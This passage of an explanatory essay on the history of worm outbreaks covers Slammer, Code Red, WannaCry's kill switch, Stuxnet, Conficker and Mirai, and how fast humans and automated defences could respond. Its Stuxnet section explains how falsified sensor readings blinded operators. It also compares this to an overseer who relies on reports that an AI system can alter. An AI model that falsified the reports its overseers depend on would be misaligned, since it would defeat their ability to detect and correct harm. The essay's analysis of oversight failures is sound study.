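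Content filtering allows more time because it stops every copy of the worm at once, including those nobody has noticed. Until filtering starts, the worm spreads freely. Starting from a single infection, it takes about twelve doublings to reach 3,600 machines, or one percent of the 360,000 that are vulnerable. At about 14 minutes per doubling, an average outbreak gets there in two and three-quarter hours. The two-hour threshold allows for outbreaks that happen to spread unusually fast. If the defence takes four hours to react instead of two, the worm can infect half the vulnerable machines instead of one percent.

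Slammer sent 4,000 probes a second among 75,000 vulnerable machines, which is equivalent to about 830 a second in a population the size of Code Red's. By these thresholds, content filtering would have had to take effect across the whole internet within a little over two minutes. The filters people set up took up to an hour and covered only some sites.

### Why partial deployment fails

The thresholds are much harder to meet when only some networks filter traffic. The researchers used a map of the internet's routes from the day of the Code Red outbreak and kept the two-hour reaction time that had worked before. When the customers of 75 percent of networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering at the 40 largest internet providers held infections below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through a large provider.

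Beyond a certain speed, however, reacting faster no longer helps. Filters at the 100 largest providers would cover 99.7 percent of the routes between networks. But if each infected machine sent 100 probes a second, the filters could not keep infections below 18 percent, even if they reacted in less than a second. Once enough machines are infected, the worm can keep spreading through the 0.3 percent of routes that are not filtered.

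Slammer was about eight times faster than that by the same measure. The model therefore suggests that Slammer would still have infected a large share of the vulnerable machines even if providers had installed automatic filters at all 100 of these networks before January 2003. The filters could have reduced the congestion and given administrators more time to patch some machines.

These results come from a simulation in which Code Red spreads somewhat faster than it really did, with a K of about 3 an hour compared with the fitted 1.8, so the real worm would have allowed more time. But the simulation also makes defence easier by assuming that all participants learn of the worm at the same time and filter it perfectly.

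### Warhol worms and flash worms

In 2002, before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues predicted two kinds of worm much faster than Code Red. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, the "Warhol worm" infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. They named it after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. The "flash worm" starts with a list of vulnerable machines, so it wastes almost no time guessing where they are. They estimated that it could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds.

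Slammer soon reached most of its targets faster than the simulated Warhol worm, even though it chose addresses at random. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford and colleagues then concluded that the 30-second estimate was far too long. They simulated a flash version of Slammer with a million vulnerable machines, using measurements of internet delays and of how fast infected machines sent packets in earlier outbreaks. Averaged over 100 runs, the simulated worm reached 95 percent of the machines in 510 milliseconds and 99 percent in 1.2 seconds. A version that had to set up connections first, as Code Red did, took 1.3 seconds to reach 95 percent.

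Half a second is only about five times the average time a packet takes to cross the internet, so a warning sent at the same time as the worm would arrive only just before it.

These times are close to a best case for the attacker. Nicol (2006) points out in *Top speed of flash worms revisited* that the result depends on finding and using machines with a lot of spare bandwidth, including a 750-megabit-per-second link for the first one. The attacker would also need an accurate list of vulnerable machines in advance. Whether the worm takes half a second or several seconds makes little difference to human response. Savage calls the dispute over Slammer's speed "literally an academic point", since such worms are "way faster than people".

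### Automatic containment and the cost of false alarms

By the time of Slammer, researchers had proposed several automatic defences. La Brea answered probes sent to unused addresses and then kept the connection open, so that the infected machine wasted time on it. It could not have slowed a worm like Slammer, which did not wait for connections. Another proposal was to limit how quickly any machine could contact new addresses. Ordinary users would rarely notice the limit, but an infected machine would hit it immediately. Moore and colleagues thought this could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine had the limit, though the worm would still spread exponentially. A third system looked for infected machines inside an organisation and used the organisation's firewalls to cut them off.

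Automatic worm detection relies on incomplete evidence. Defenders can set up decoy machines that no legitimate user should contact, or look for the same piece of data appearing unusually often across a network. Both methods become more reliable with more evidence, but collecting it takes time. With Slammer, waiting another 30 seconds would have meant more than ten times as many infections. A system that acts sooner will more often mistake ordinary traffic for a worm, and there is no time for a person to check first.

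The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system blocks. With blacklisting, a false alarm cuts off an uninfected machine. Content filtering is less likely to block innocent traffic if the system looks for a well-chosen fragment, but a bad choice could block a legitimate service everywhere at once. Slammer's port carried almost no other traffic, so blocking it by mistake would have done little harm, whereas a mistaken block on web traffic would have cut off many of the services the defence was supposed to protect.

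Even a good detector would act too late against a flash worm if it let traffic through while analysing it. Staniford and colleagues therefore suggest that networks would have to hold suspicious traffic until a detector had determined whether it was a worm. Some legitimate traffic that would otherwise be wrongly blocked would only be delayed, but legitimate traffic would face delays every day, even when no worm was spreading. The researchers did not expect a containment system to solve the problem soon. They wrote that the best hope for the time being was to keep attackers from getting a list of vulnerable machines.

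## Was WannaCry stopped by design or by luck?

Slammer finished spreading before anyone could respond, but WannaCry took hours, and someone stopped it. WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It appeared on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers. About six and a half hours after it appeared, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web domain that he had noticed the program trying to contact. New copies of the worm then began shutting down, which Hutchins had not expected.

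### A check for a missing website

WannaCry got into Windows computers through a flaw in SMB, the protocol they use to share files. The attack code, called EternalBlue, allegedly came from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak.

According to Lee, Mercer and colleagues at the security group Cisco Talos, the worm then installed a hidden entrance called DoublePulsar on the new machine and used it to deliver and start the main program. That program first requested a web page from a long domain name that looked like random typing. It would quit if the request succeeded, but nobody had registered the name, so at first the request always failed. The program then attacked other machines on the local network and at random internet addresses, encrypted the victim's files and demanded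 $300 in Bitcoin.

### Friday 12 May

The first requests for the domain came at 8:24 a.m. British time, according to Lee and colleagues. Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, was one of the first large organisations to report an attack, and the worm also hit FedEx, Deutsche Bahn and Renault. English hospitals began reporting problems in the late morning. NHS England, which runs the health service there, was first notified at 1:06 p.m.

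Hutchins published his account the next day under his pseudonym, MalwareTech (2017), in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*. He was supposed to be on holiday that week. At about 10 a.m. on the day of the attack, he checked a British platform where security staff share information about threats, saw nothing significant and later went out to lunch. When he got back at about 2:30, the platform was full of posts about hospitals. He reasoned that staff across the country would not all have opened malicious emails at once, so the program had to be spreading some other way. A fellow researcher known as Kafeine helped him get a copy. Hutchins ran it on a test machine, saw it look up an unregistered domain and promptly registered the name.

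The registration happened at about 3 p.m., judging by *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (Neino, 2017). Kryptos Logic was Hutchins's employer. Ars Technica, quoted in Snopes (2017), put the registration an hour earlier, but by his own account Hutchins was not home yet at that time.

For more than three hours, nobody on Hutchins's team knew what the registration had done. An analyst at Talos asked him for his sample and could not get it to run. Hutchins was too busy to investigate because his servers were near capacity. At 6:23 p.m. he asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. About five minutes later the employee told him, wrongly, that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins settled the matter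 by running the worm twice. It did nothing when it could reach the domain, but encrypted his test machine when the domain was blocked.

NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and decided to lead the response at 6:45 p.m., almost four hours after the kill-switch domain went live.

### The effect on hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The worm locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them. Like the sites that disconnected during the Morris outbreak, they then had trouble getting news. Staff passed information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

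The worm also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. At least 139 patients urgently referred for suspected cancer had their appointments cancelled.

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a baseline period. Infected trusts had about 6 percent fewer admissions per day, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. If the worm had infected every trust equally badly, the figure would have been about £35 million. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm. A government estimate that they cite includes £73 million for recovering data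 and restoring systems, much more than the cost of lost care.

The timing of the halt probably affected which hospitals were infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions, and NHS England believes this is because the worm reached those regions early in the day. Over the following months, officials found 92 more organisations, including 21 trusts, whose computers had contacted the domain. This may have protected some of them, but others may have contacted it as part of their own security work, and NHS England does not know which organisations were protected.

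### Why would a worm check for a website?

The domain became known as a "kill switch", and WannaCry's author may have intended it as a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Hutchins thought it was more likely a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for a domain that does not exist. A program can therefore contact an unregistered domain and quit if it gets an answer, which suggests it is being studied. Necurs, another malicious program, made this check more safely by looking up five random domains and quitting only if all five led to the same address. WannaCry always used the same domain, so a single registration made every copy that could reach it quit as if it were in a sandbox.

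Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report for the security company Sophos, also considers the sandbox explanation more likely. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfactory, because anyone who writes such programs should know that researchers quickly register the domains they find, and because there are much better ways to build a kill switch or detect a sandbox. This is a fair objection if WannaCry's author was competent, which is uncertain.

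Even if the check was a deliberate kill switch, the attackers designed it for their own use. Defenders had not put it there and could not have counted on finding it, so whether it was deliberate matters less for the question of control than it might seem.

### What was luck and what was not

Ghafur and colleagues call the same-day halt "fortuitous", and Mackenzie calls it a lucky break. But two weeks after the outbreak, Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, wrote in *WannaCry* (2017) that "this was no accident", although it acknowledged that nobody had initially realised the domain was a kill switch.

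Both descriptions are partly right. Hutchins's job was to find ways to track and stop botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by an attacker. He had registered several thousand domains in the previous year. Infected machines often contact a domain for instructions, so a researcher who owns that domain can point it to a "sinkhole", a server that records which machines connect. The researcher can then see how large the outbreak is, notify victims and sometimes interfere with the program. Hutchins had the servers ready, knew people who could get him a sample of the program and had access to the platform where hospitals' problems first showed up.

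Grooten argues that someone was bound to register the domain and that Hutchins was merely first. This seems right, since Huss independently worked out what the domain did on the same day. Lucky timing therefore probably stopped the worm only hours sooner, though those hours mattered while it was encrypting hospital computers. The worm's author had also made the discovery easy. Maor Hizkiev, an engineer quoted in IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*, thinks that simple code protection would have delayed researchers by at least a day.

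The greatest piece of luck was that the worm tried to connect to a domain and quit if it succeeded. Hutchins did not know this when he registered the domain. His routine was a sensible way to gather information, and would have been just as sensible if the worm had connected and kept spreading.

### What the domain could not do

The domain did not help machines that the worm had already encrypted. *Ransomware* (2022), a paper on attacks against Windows networks, notes that a decryption tool appeared a week later, after victims had paid, restored backups or wiped their machines. Copies already running kept attacking other computers. Requests for the domain peaked nearly ten hours after the first request, about three hours after Hutchins had registered it.

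The domain also did not protect machines that could not reach it. Some organisations had cut important servers off from the internet for safety, so a copy of WannaCry that reached one over the internal network would get no answer from the domain and start encrypting. The same could happen in companies that sent web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server, because WannaCry could not use one, according to Recorded Future.

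Some network operators made matters worse by following normal practice. Security staff usually block domains that malware uses, but DomainTools points out that blocking this one would have let the worm run. A reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, reported that his Dutch internet provider had cut him off just because his browser had looked up the domain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped prevent people from mistaking Hutchins's servers for the attackers'.

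Stopping the worm also depended on keeping the domain online. Unknown attackers tried to knock it offline by flooding it with traffic, at first using Mirai, a botnet that had earlier disrupted major websites. If they had succeeded, new copies of the worm would have started encrypting files again. Kryptos Logic's staff worked through the first night to keep the servers running, and Amazon and Cloudflare later provided free help. The domain was still needed two years later. Jamie Hankins, who had worked on the response with Hutchins, said it prevented about 60 million "detonations" in June 2019 alone.

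### How many infections did it prevent?

Numbers like that are hard to interpret because they count attempts, not computers. In the first two weeks, Kryptos Logic recorded requests from about 727,000 internet addresses that it considered likely victims. As with Code Red, reassigned addresses could inflate this count, while machines that shared an address could shrink it. After allowing for restarts and filtering out the flooding attacks, the company estimated that the domain had averted 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". It also estimated that the worm had reached 2 to 3 million separate computers without damaging them.

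The reinfections inflate the total. A vulnerable machine stays vulnerable after the worm quits, so infected neighbours can attack it repeatedly. Without the domain, the worm would have encrypted the machine once. In one organisation, a single infection on 18 May had led to almost 150,000 requests a week later, which Kryptos Logic guessed represented between 15,000 and 150,000 machines.

The company's other figures are no more certain. In May it estimated that the worm had damaged a few hundred thousand systems before the halt, but in June Neino told Congress that it might have affected one to two million. He also said that the 60 million attempts blocked in the first month could have hit at least 10 to 15 million separate systems. By December, the count had reached about 900 million attempts, according to Kryptos Logic's end-of-year *WannaCry* post (2017). Kryptos Logic had the best data,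 but it also had an obvious interest in reporting a large number. The domain very probably spared more machines than the worm had encrypted, but it is much less clear how many more.

The protection also had a drawback. Because owners of the spared machines saw no damage, many did not know they still needed the patch.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, a program called NotPetya attacked through the same vulnerability. It had no domain that anyone could register to stop it. According to TechCentral, Hutchins "was only an observer" this time.

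NotPetya could also spread to patched machines by using a tool called Mimikatz to collect passwords from a computer's memory, as SmarterMSP explains. Craig Williams of Cisco Talos called it the fastest-spreading malware the group had seen. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," he said, as quoted by InsideHook.

The shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers at a cost of up to $300 million, according to Fortune (2018). FedEx lost at least as much. The usual figure for the total damage, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment cited in WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed the figure to the magazine, but it remains an official estimate without a published method. Luck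 also played a part in Maersk's recovery, which depended on a single backup in Ghana that survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

The difference in damage is not a reliable measure of the kill switch's value, because the two programs differed in other ways. NotPetya had its second method of spreading, and the American and British governments attributed it to Russia, describing it as a destructive attack rather than an attempt to make money. A kill-switch domain might not have helped much against NotPetya either, because Hutchins registered WannaCry's domain six and a half hours after the worm appeared, and if Williams is right, many of NotPetya's victims had only seconds.

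The comparison still shows why a halted outbreak is weak evidence of control. The researchers who stopped WannaCry in May had the same skills and routine in June, and more experience, but they could not stop NotPetya. Their methods worked when the attacker had left an opening. Halts designed in advance, such as trading pauses on stock exchanges, do not depend on a mistake by whoever caused the problem.

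Altered copies of WannaCry itself are a closer comparison. Hutchins had warned that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. On 14 May, two days after the outbreak, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a copy in which someone had done so. Its encryption file was corrupt, so it could spread but could not lock anyone's files. Mackenzie reports that Sophos blocked 5.1 million WannaCry attacks on its customers in the last three months of 2018, and that the copy from 14 May accounted for more of them than any other version. Sophos obtained 2,725 versions, which together made up almost all the attacks, and every one bypassed the check and had a corrupt encryption file. Nobody stopped the worm from spreading, and its victims kept their files only because of that corrupt file. Its survival does not prove that people were unable to stop it, since they had less reason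 to fight a worm that did no visible damage.

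## How did Stuxnet do damage for years without being noticed?

Stuxnet, a worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, while hiding the attack from the plant's operators. It was in circulation by November 2007, but nobody identified it until June 2010. Slammer was obvious within minutes and left people no time to act. The engineers at Natanz had plenty of time, but they did not know they were under attack.

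The worm went unidentified for years, but it is less clear that it did damage for that long. The evidence of heavy losses comes mainly from a few months around the end of 2009.

### From 2005 to 2010

*Stuxnet 0.5*, a report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, analyses the earliest known version of the worm, version 0.5. The worm's developers registered its update servers in November 2005 under the name of a fake advertising agency. On 15 November 2007, someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. This version was programmed to stop spreading after 4 July 2009.

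Stuxnet's developers had a replacement ready by then. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, they compiled it on 22 June 2009, and it infected its first computer about twelve hours later. They released further versions in March and April 2010. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

The two generations of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges in different ways. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives the fullest account of both. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, considers the earlier attack about ten times as complex as the later one.

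### The pressure attack

A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms, which are useful for fuel or weapons, from the heavier ones. At Natanz, 164 centrifuges made up a cascade, in which the gas passed through 15 stages. Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers, operated the valves and motors.

Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, was an old and unreliable design, so engineers built a protection system that let a cascade keep running when some of its machines failed. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others. This could raise the gas pressure in the rest of the stage, which strains the rotors (the spinning tubes), so each stage also had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure got too high.

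Stuxnet 0.5 took over this protection system. It waited about a month, until the cascades were running steadily. It then recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The operators' screens and any software that was supposed to raise an alarm received the recording instead of the real readings.

Stuxnet closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked, including all those at the two ends, where gas normally left. Gas kept flowing in, and the pressure rose. The exhaust valves should have opened, but Langner believes the worm had changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure, however high, counted as normal. The worm also blocked attempts to change the valve settings.

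This phase ended when the pressure reached about five times its expected level, or after about two hours at most. McDonald and colleagues think such pressure could have done serious damage and even turned the gas solid. Langner argues that the attackers were trying to avoid wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once, because engineers would soon have worked out why. He thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), similarly concludes that the attack, which affected only six of a module's 18 cascades, could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious, but nobody outside the operation knows whether it worked.

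### The speed attack

The 2009 version attacked the motors instead. It commanded them to speed up from about 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600, and returned them to normal after 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again, which took 50 minutes. The cycle restarted after another 27 days, so the worm interfered with the motors for only about an hour in every 54 days.

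The higher speed was close to the most that an IR-1 rotor can withstand. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), another report from the institute, says the rotors may not have reached it. It calculates that 15 minutes of acceleration would have brought them to between 79,000 and 83,000 revolutions per minute, which might still have broken them. Slowing down was dangerous too, because a rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds and can break each time.

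Stuxnet's speed attack stayed hidden by suspending the controller's normal program, which updated the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that displayed those values would have kept showing the last ones from before the attack, and they looked right because the speed is supposed to be constant. The worm also switched off the warnings that the motors' power supplies would otherwise have given. Popular accounts usually say that Stuxnet hid the speed changes by replaying recorded data, and Gupta's *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters* still does. Langner, who helped uncover the recording trick, says that only the pressure attack used it.

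### Why the breakages looked ordinary

Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz, told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. With about 8,700 installed, that would be up to 870 a year. The engineers expected breakages, had a system for isolating broken machines and kept replacements ready. A grey dot marked each isolated centrifuge on the control room screens, and Langner points out that these dots are visible even in official press photographs from 2008.

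The attack exploited this tolerance for failure. A few extra breakages after each attack would have looked like bad luck or bad workmanship, especially because the speed attack strained the rotors in two different ways, making the cause harder to find from the wreckage. Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon", meant to shorten the life of the centrifuges and leave the engineers doubting their competence.

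The losses were visible to inspectors. In February 2010, four months before anyone identified the worm, the IAEA reported that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, but the report did not explain what had gone wrong.

### How many centrifuges, and how much delay?

Albright and colleagues made the usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage, about 1,000 centrifuges. They based it on the IAEA's quarterly reports, which suggested that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. That is more centrifuges in a few months than normally fail in a year.

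The institute presented Stuxnet as a reasonable but unproven explanation for the centrifuge losses. The worm's code supported this explanation because it returned the motors to almost exactly the IR-1 centrifuge's nominal speed. But the worm attacked only if it found particular models of power supply, and the institute could not confirm that the plant used them. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have caused the losses, although that would not explain why the centrifuges ran for months before failing. In November 2010, President Ahmadinejad admitted that a software attack had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges, but he did not name Stuxnet.

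Ten months after this cautious assessment, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated without qualification that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner was more careful in 2013, noting that nobody knew how many controllers the worm had infected and that the problems at Natanz could in theory have had another cause. The figure of 1,000 is plausible, but it is not a count of centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed.

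Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme differ even more. Langner puts it at two years, while Gupta repeats a claim of several years. The institute's February 2011 report, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium". Production rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when the centrifuges were supposedly breaking, then held steady. By November 2010, about 4,800 centrifuges were operating, up from just under 4,000 a year earlier, according to Oneindia's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 Iranian nuke fuel centrifuges a year ago* (2011).

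Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The production figures make a long interruption of enrichment very unlikely, but they cannot show how fast the plant would have grown without the attack. Output was far below what the centrifuges were supposed to produce, and for much of 2010 the plant used more gas per kilogram of output. The losses may also have mattered later, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, according to the institute's report as quoted by Iran Times. A two-year delay is possible, but that estimate rests largely on Langner's judgement, and the published evidence does not support a longer delay.

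### How the worm was found

Stuxnet 0.5 could spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. This kept it away from most computers, but someone had to get an infected file to the right engineer. Langner suspects that the attackers later lost their direct route into the plant. Newer versions could copy themselves through USB sticks and local networks. They used previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates that made the worm look like legitimate software.

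These additions made the worm much easier to find. Langner thinks contractors at Natanz carried it on their laptops to their other clients. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. According to Langner, an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the code for spreading. He therefore rejects as impossible the popular story that a programming error let the worm escape from the plant's controllers onto an engineer's laptop.

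On 17 June 2010, Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, read a report that a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting (Zetter, 2011). The company found the worm on that computer. As with the Morris worm, people noticed it because of a side effect that its author presumably did not want. Langner doubts that anyone would ever have found the older version without the newer one, which still contained disabled parts of the pressure attack.

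After researchers obtained the program, they needed months to understand it. Symantec reported on 6 August that it could alter controllers and hide the changes. According to Langner (2011), his team publicly named Iran's nuclear programme as the target on 16 September and published the finding about recorded sensor data on 15 November. As late as 9 December, Kerr, Rollins and Theohary (2010) told the US Congress in *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* that the target, "if any", was unknown. Symantec did not identify the 2007 sample as an early version of Stuxnet until 2013.

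Finding the worm did not stop it. In August 2010, Iran blocked connections to the servers that controlled it, but copies already on the plant's controllers could keep running without instructions from them. Langner says the attackers had no way to switch those copies off. Someone at the plant would have had to reload each controller from a clean computer.

### When the reading is false

Oversight failed differently with Slammer and Stuxnet. Administrators noticed Slammer almost immediately, but even a minute's delay let it infect many times more machines. Finding Stuxnet a month earlier would have prevented only about one more speed attack on each infected cascade. The engineers could have investigated for weeks and still prevented much of the damage, but they didn't know there was anything to investigate.

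A faster response therefore helps against a worm like Slammer but not against one like Stuxnet. Automation doesn't solve the problem either. An automatic safety system typically acts when some reading rises above a threshold. At Natanz, the exhaust valve opened when the measured gas pressure exceeded a set level, which works only as long as the measurement rises with the real pressure. During the attack, the measurement stayed at its normal value, below the threshold, so even a quicker valve would have stayed shut however high the real pressure went. Lowering the threshold would not have helped unless it was set below the normal reading, and then the valve would have been open all the time.

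Replacing the automatic system with a person would have made no difference, since the operators' screens showed the same false values. The pause that interrupted the 2010 flash crash, by contrast, worked because the exchange's system had accurate prices. An overseer who relies on reports that an AI system produces and can alter has the same weakness as the operators at Natanz.

A second measurement that the attacker does not control can help. The speed attack left the plant's protection system alone, so it could still detect and isolate vibrating centrifuges. This probably limited the damage, but the engineers learned from it only that centrifuges were breaking, which they already knew. Langner thinks staff could also have heard the motors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection. That would have been harder if the rotors lost less than a fifth of their speed before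 the attack ended, which Albright and colleagues consider possible. If the engineers had had a reason to examine the network traffic, they would have found something suspicious within hours, as Langner's team did in its laboratory.

Covert failures are also harder to count than loud ones, because we know only about those that someone eventually found. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that had gone unidentified for about two decades. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, it introduces small errors into the results of engineering software, including a simulation program that Iran is thought to have used. The Slovenian article *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026) notes that there is no evidence fast16 was ever used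 for sabotage. If it was, the victims may have blamed their own calculations.

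## Did the worm outbreaks change security practice enough?

Microsoft released a patch for Slammer's flaw about six months before the worm appeared, and one for WannaCry's flaw two months before, so nearly all of those infections were avoidable. After the outbreaks of the early 2000s, software companies automated much of this protection, and worms that attack random addresses became rarer. But later worms got in through weak passwords, USB sticks, internet-connected cameras and, since 2025, the registry where programmers share code. The new practices have limited worms and changed how they spread, but haven't prevented them.

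### Why machines stay unpatched

A large outbreak gets people to patch. The flaw Code Red exploited had been public for a month when the worm struck in July 2001, but hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked the available patch. Staniford and colleagues estimate that owners fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in the 11 days before the worm returned. Many of the rest stayed vulnerable. Code Red came back stronger every month, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

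Some owners don't know they have the vulnerable software. Slammer's flaw was also in a small version of SQL Server that other companies built into their products, so many people ran it without knowing. Other owners know they have it but can't fix it themselves. Britain's National Audit Office found that some hospital equipment, such as MRI scanners, ran on Windows and that hospitals generally relied on the supplier to update it. The health service's IT body had sent out alerts about the WannaCry patch in March and April 2017, but the health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on them.

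Many delays in patching are deliberate. A patch can break other software, so careful organisations test it first, and installing it often means taking a working system offline. The owner bears the work and disruption immediately, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whom the machine would have attacked if infected. Even Microsoft had left some of its servers unpatched when Slammer began to spread.

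### Safer defaults

The biggest change came in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. It switched on a firewall that blocked most unsolicited connections from the internet. Earlier copies of XP had a firewall, but it was off by default. The update also urged users to turn on automatic patching, and by 2015 the home edition of Windows 10 installed patches without giving users much choice.

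Microsoft also made buffer overflows harder to exploit. Service Pack 2 could mark areas of memory as data only, so that the processor would not run any code an attacker had written there. Windows Vista later began loading programs at unpredictable addresses, which made it harder for an attacker to direct the computer to a particular piece of code. Attackers have found ways around both measures, but a working attack now usually takes more skill than it did in 2003.

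Coordinated disclosure also became normal practice. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once a patch is ready. The Slammer flaw was disclosed this way, but the practice does not help much if people don't install the patch. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. People already had little time to patch in 2003 and 2004. The Blaster worm appeared 26 days after the relevant patch in 2003, and Sasser 17 days after in 2004. In March 2004 the Witty worm started spreading the day after the announcement of a flaw in a security company's firewall products, and it reached most of its roughly 12,000 targets in 45 minutes.

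### Fewer targets or less interest?

One plausible reason random-scanning worms became rarer is that they had fewer machines to attack. Firewalls that hide half of the vulnerable machines make a worm spread half as fast. Home routers had a similar effect, because they usually stop probes sent to random addresses. The Zotob worm of August 2005 fits this explanation, because it mainly hit Windows 2000, which had no built-in firewall.

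The other reason is money. Slammer earned its author nothing and was obvious to everyone within minutes. A criminal who wants to sell access to a computer, or a spy who wants to read its files, needs the computer to keep working and its owner not to notice. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues had already warned of slow worms that would hide in normal traffic and could take over more than ten million machines.

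Attackers now use both speed and stealth, but mostly without worms. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the security company Mandiant's investigations from 2025. In espionage cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. In criminal cases, one group often breaks in and another runs the ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

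Software defaults became safer at about the same time as cybercrime became profitable, so the number of worms per year can't show how much each contributed to the decline in worms. But whenever someone released a capable worm, it still spread widely. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of Windows machines thirteen years after Service Pack 2. A shortage of targets therefore can't fully explain the decline, which also depends partly on what attackers happen to want.

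### Conficker and Mirai

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the flaw it used. Later versions could also spread through USB sticks and by guessing passwords on office networks, so patching alone did not keep them out. Estimates of the number of infected machines range from a few million to more than ten million.

At first, machines infected with Conficker checked a new list of 250 web domains each day for instructions. In early 2009, Microsoft and other companies formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the domains before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that chose from 50,000 domains a day, so the group had to enlist domain registries around the world. The group largely kept the creators from controlling the infected machines, but it could not clean them. *Post-Mortem of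 a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, after the attackers had abandoned them, and that national clean-up programmes had made no visible difference.

Mirai spread in 2016 by logging in to cameras, video recorders and home routers with about 60 factory-set names and passwords that owners had never changed, not by exploiting a software flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. The number of infected devices initially doubled every 75 minutes, more slowly than in the Code Red outbreak, perhaps because the devices had little computing power and guessing passwords takes time.

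People had hours to act against Mirai, but few could do anything useful. Restarting a device removed the worm, but another copy could reinfect it within minutes if the password stayed the same. The improvements to Windows did not protect these devices, many of which had no automatic updates, and few owners had any reason to think about a camera's password. In October 2016, Mirai's operators flooded Dyn, a company that directed users to many large websites, with traffic and made sites such as Twitter and Netflix unreachable for parts of a day. The worm's code was already public, and others built new versions from it.

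### The npm worms

The most recent worms spread through npm, the main registry for packages of reusable JavaScript code. A typical program depends on hundreds of packages, which npm downloads automatically, often along with updates. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to exploit these automatic downloads.

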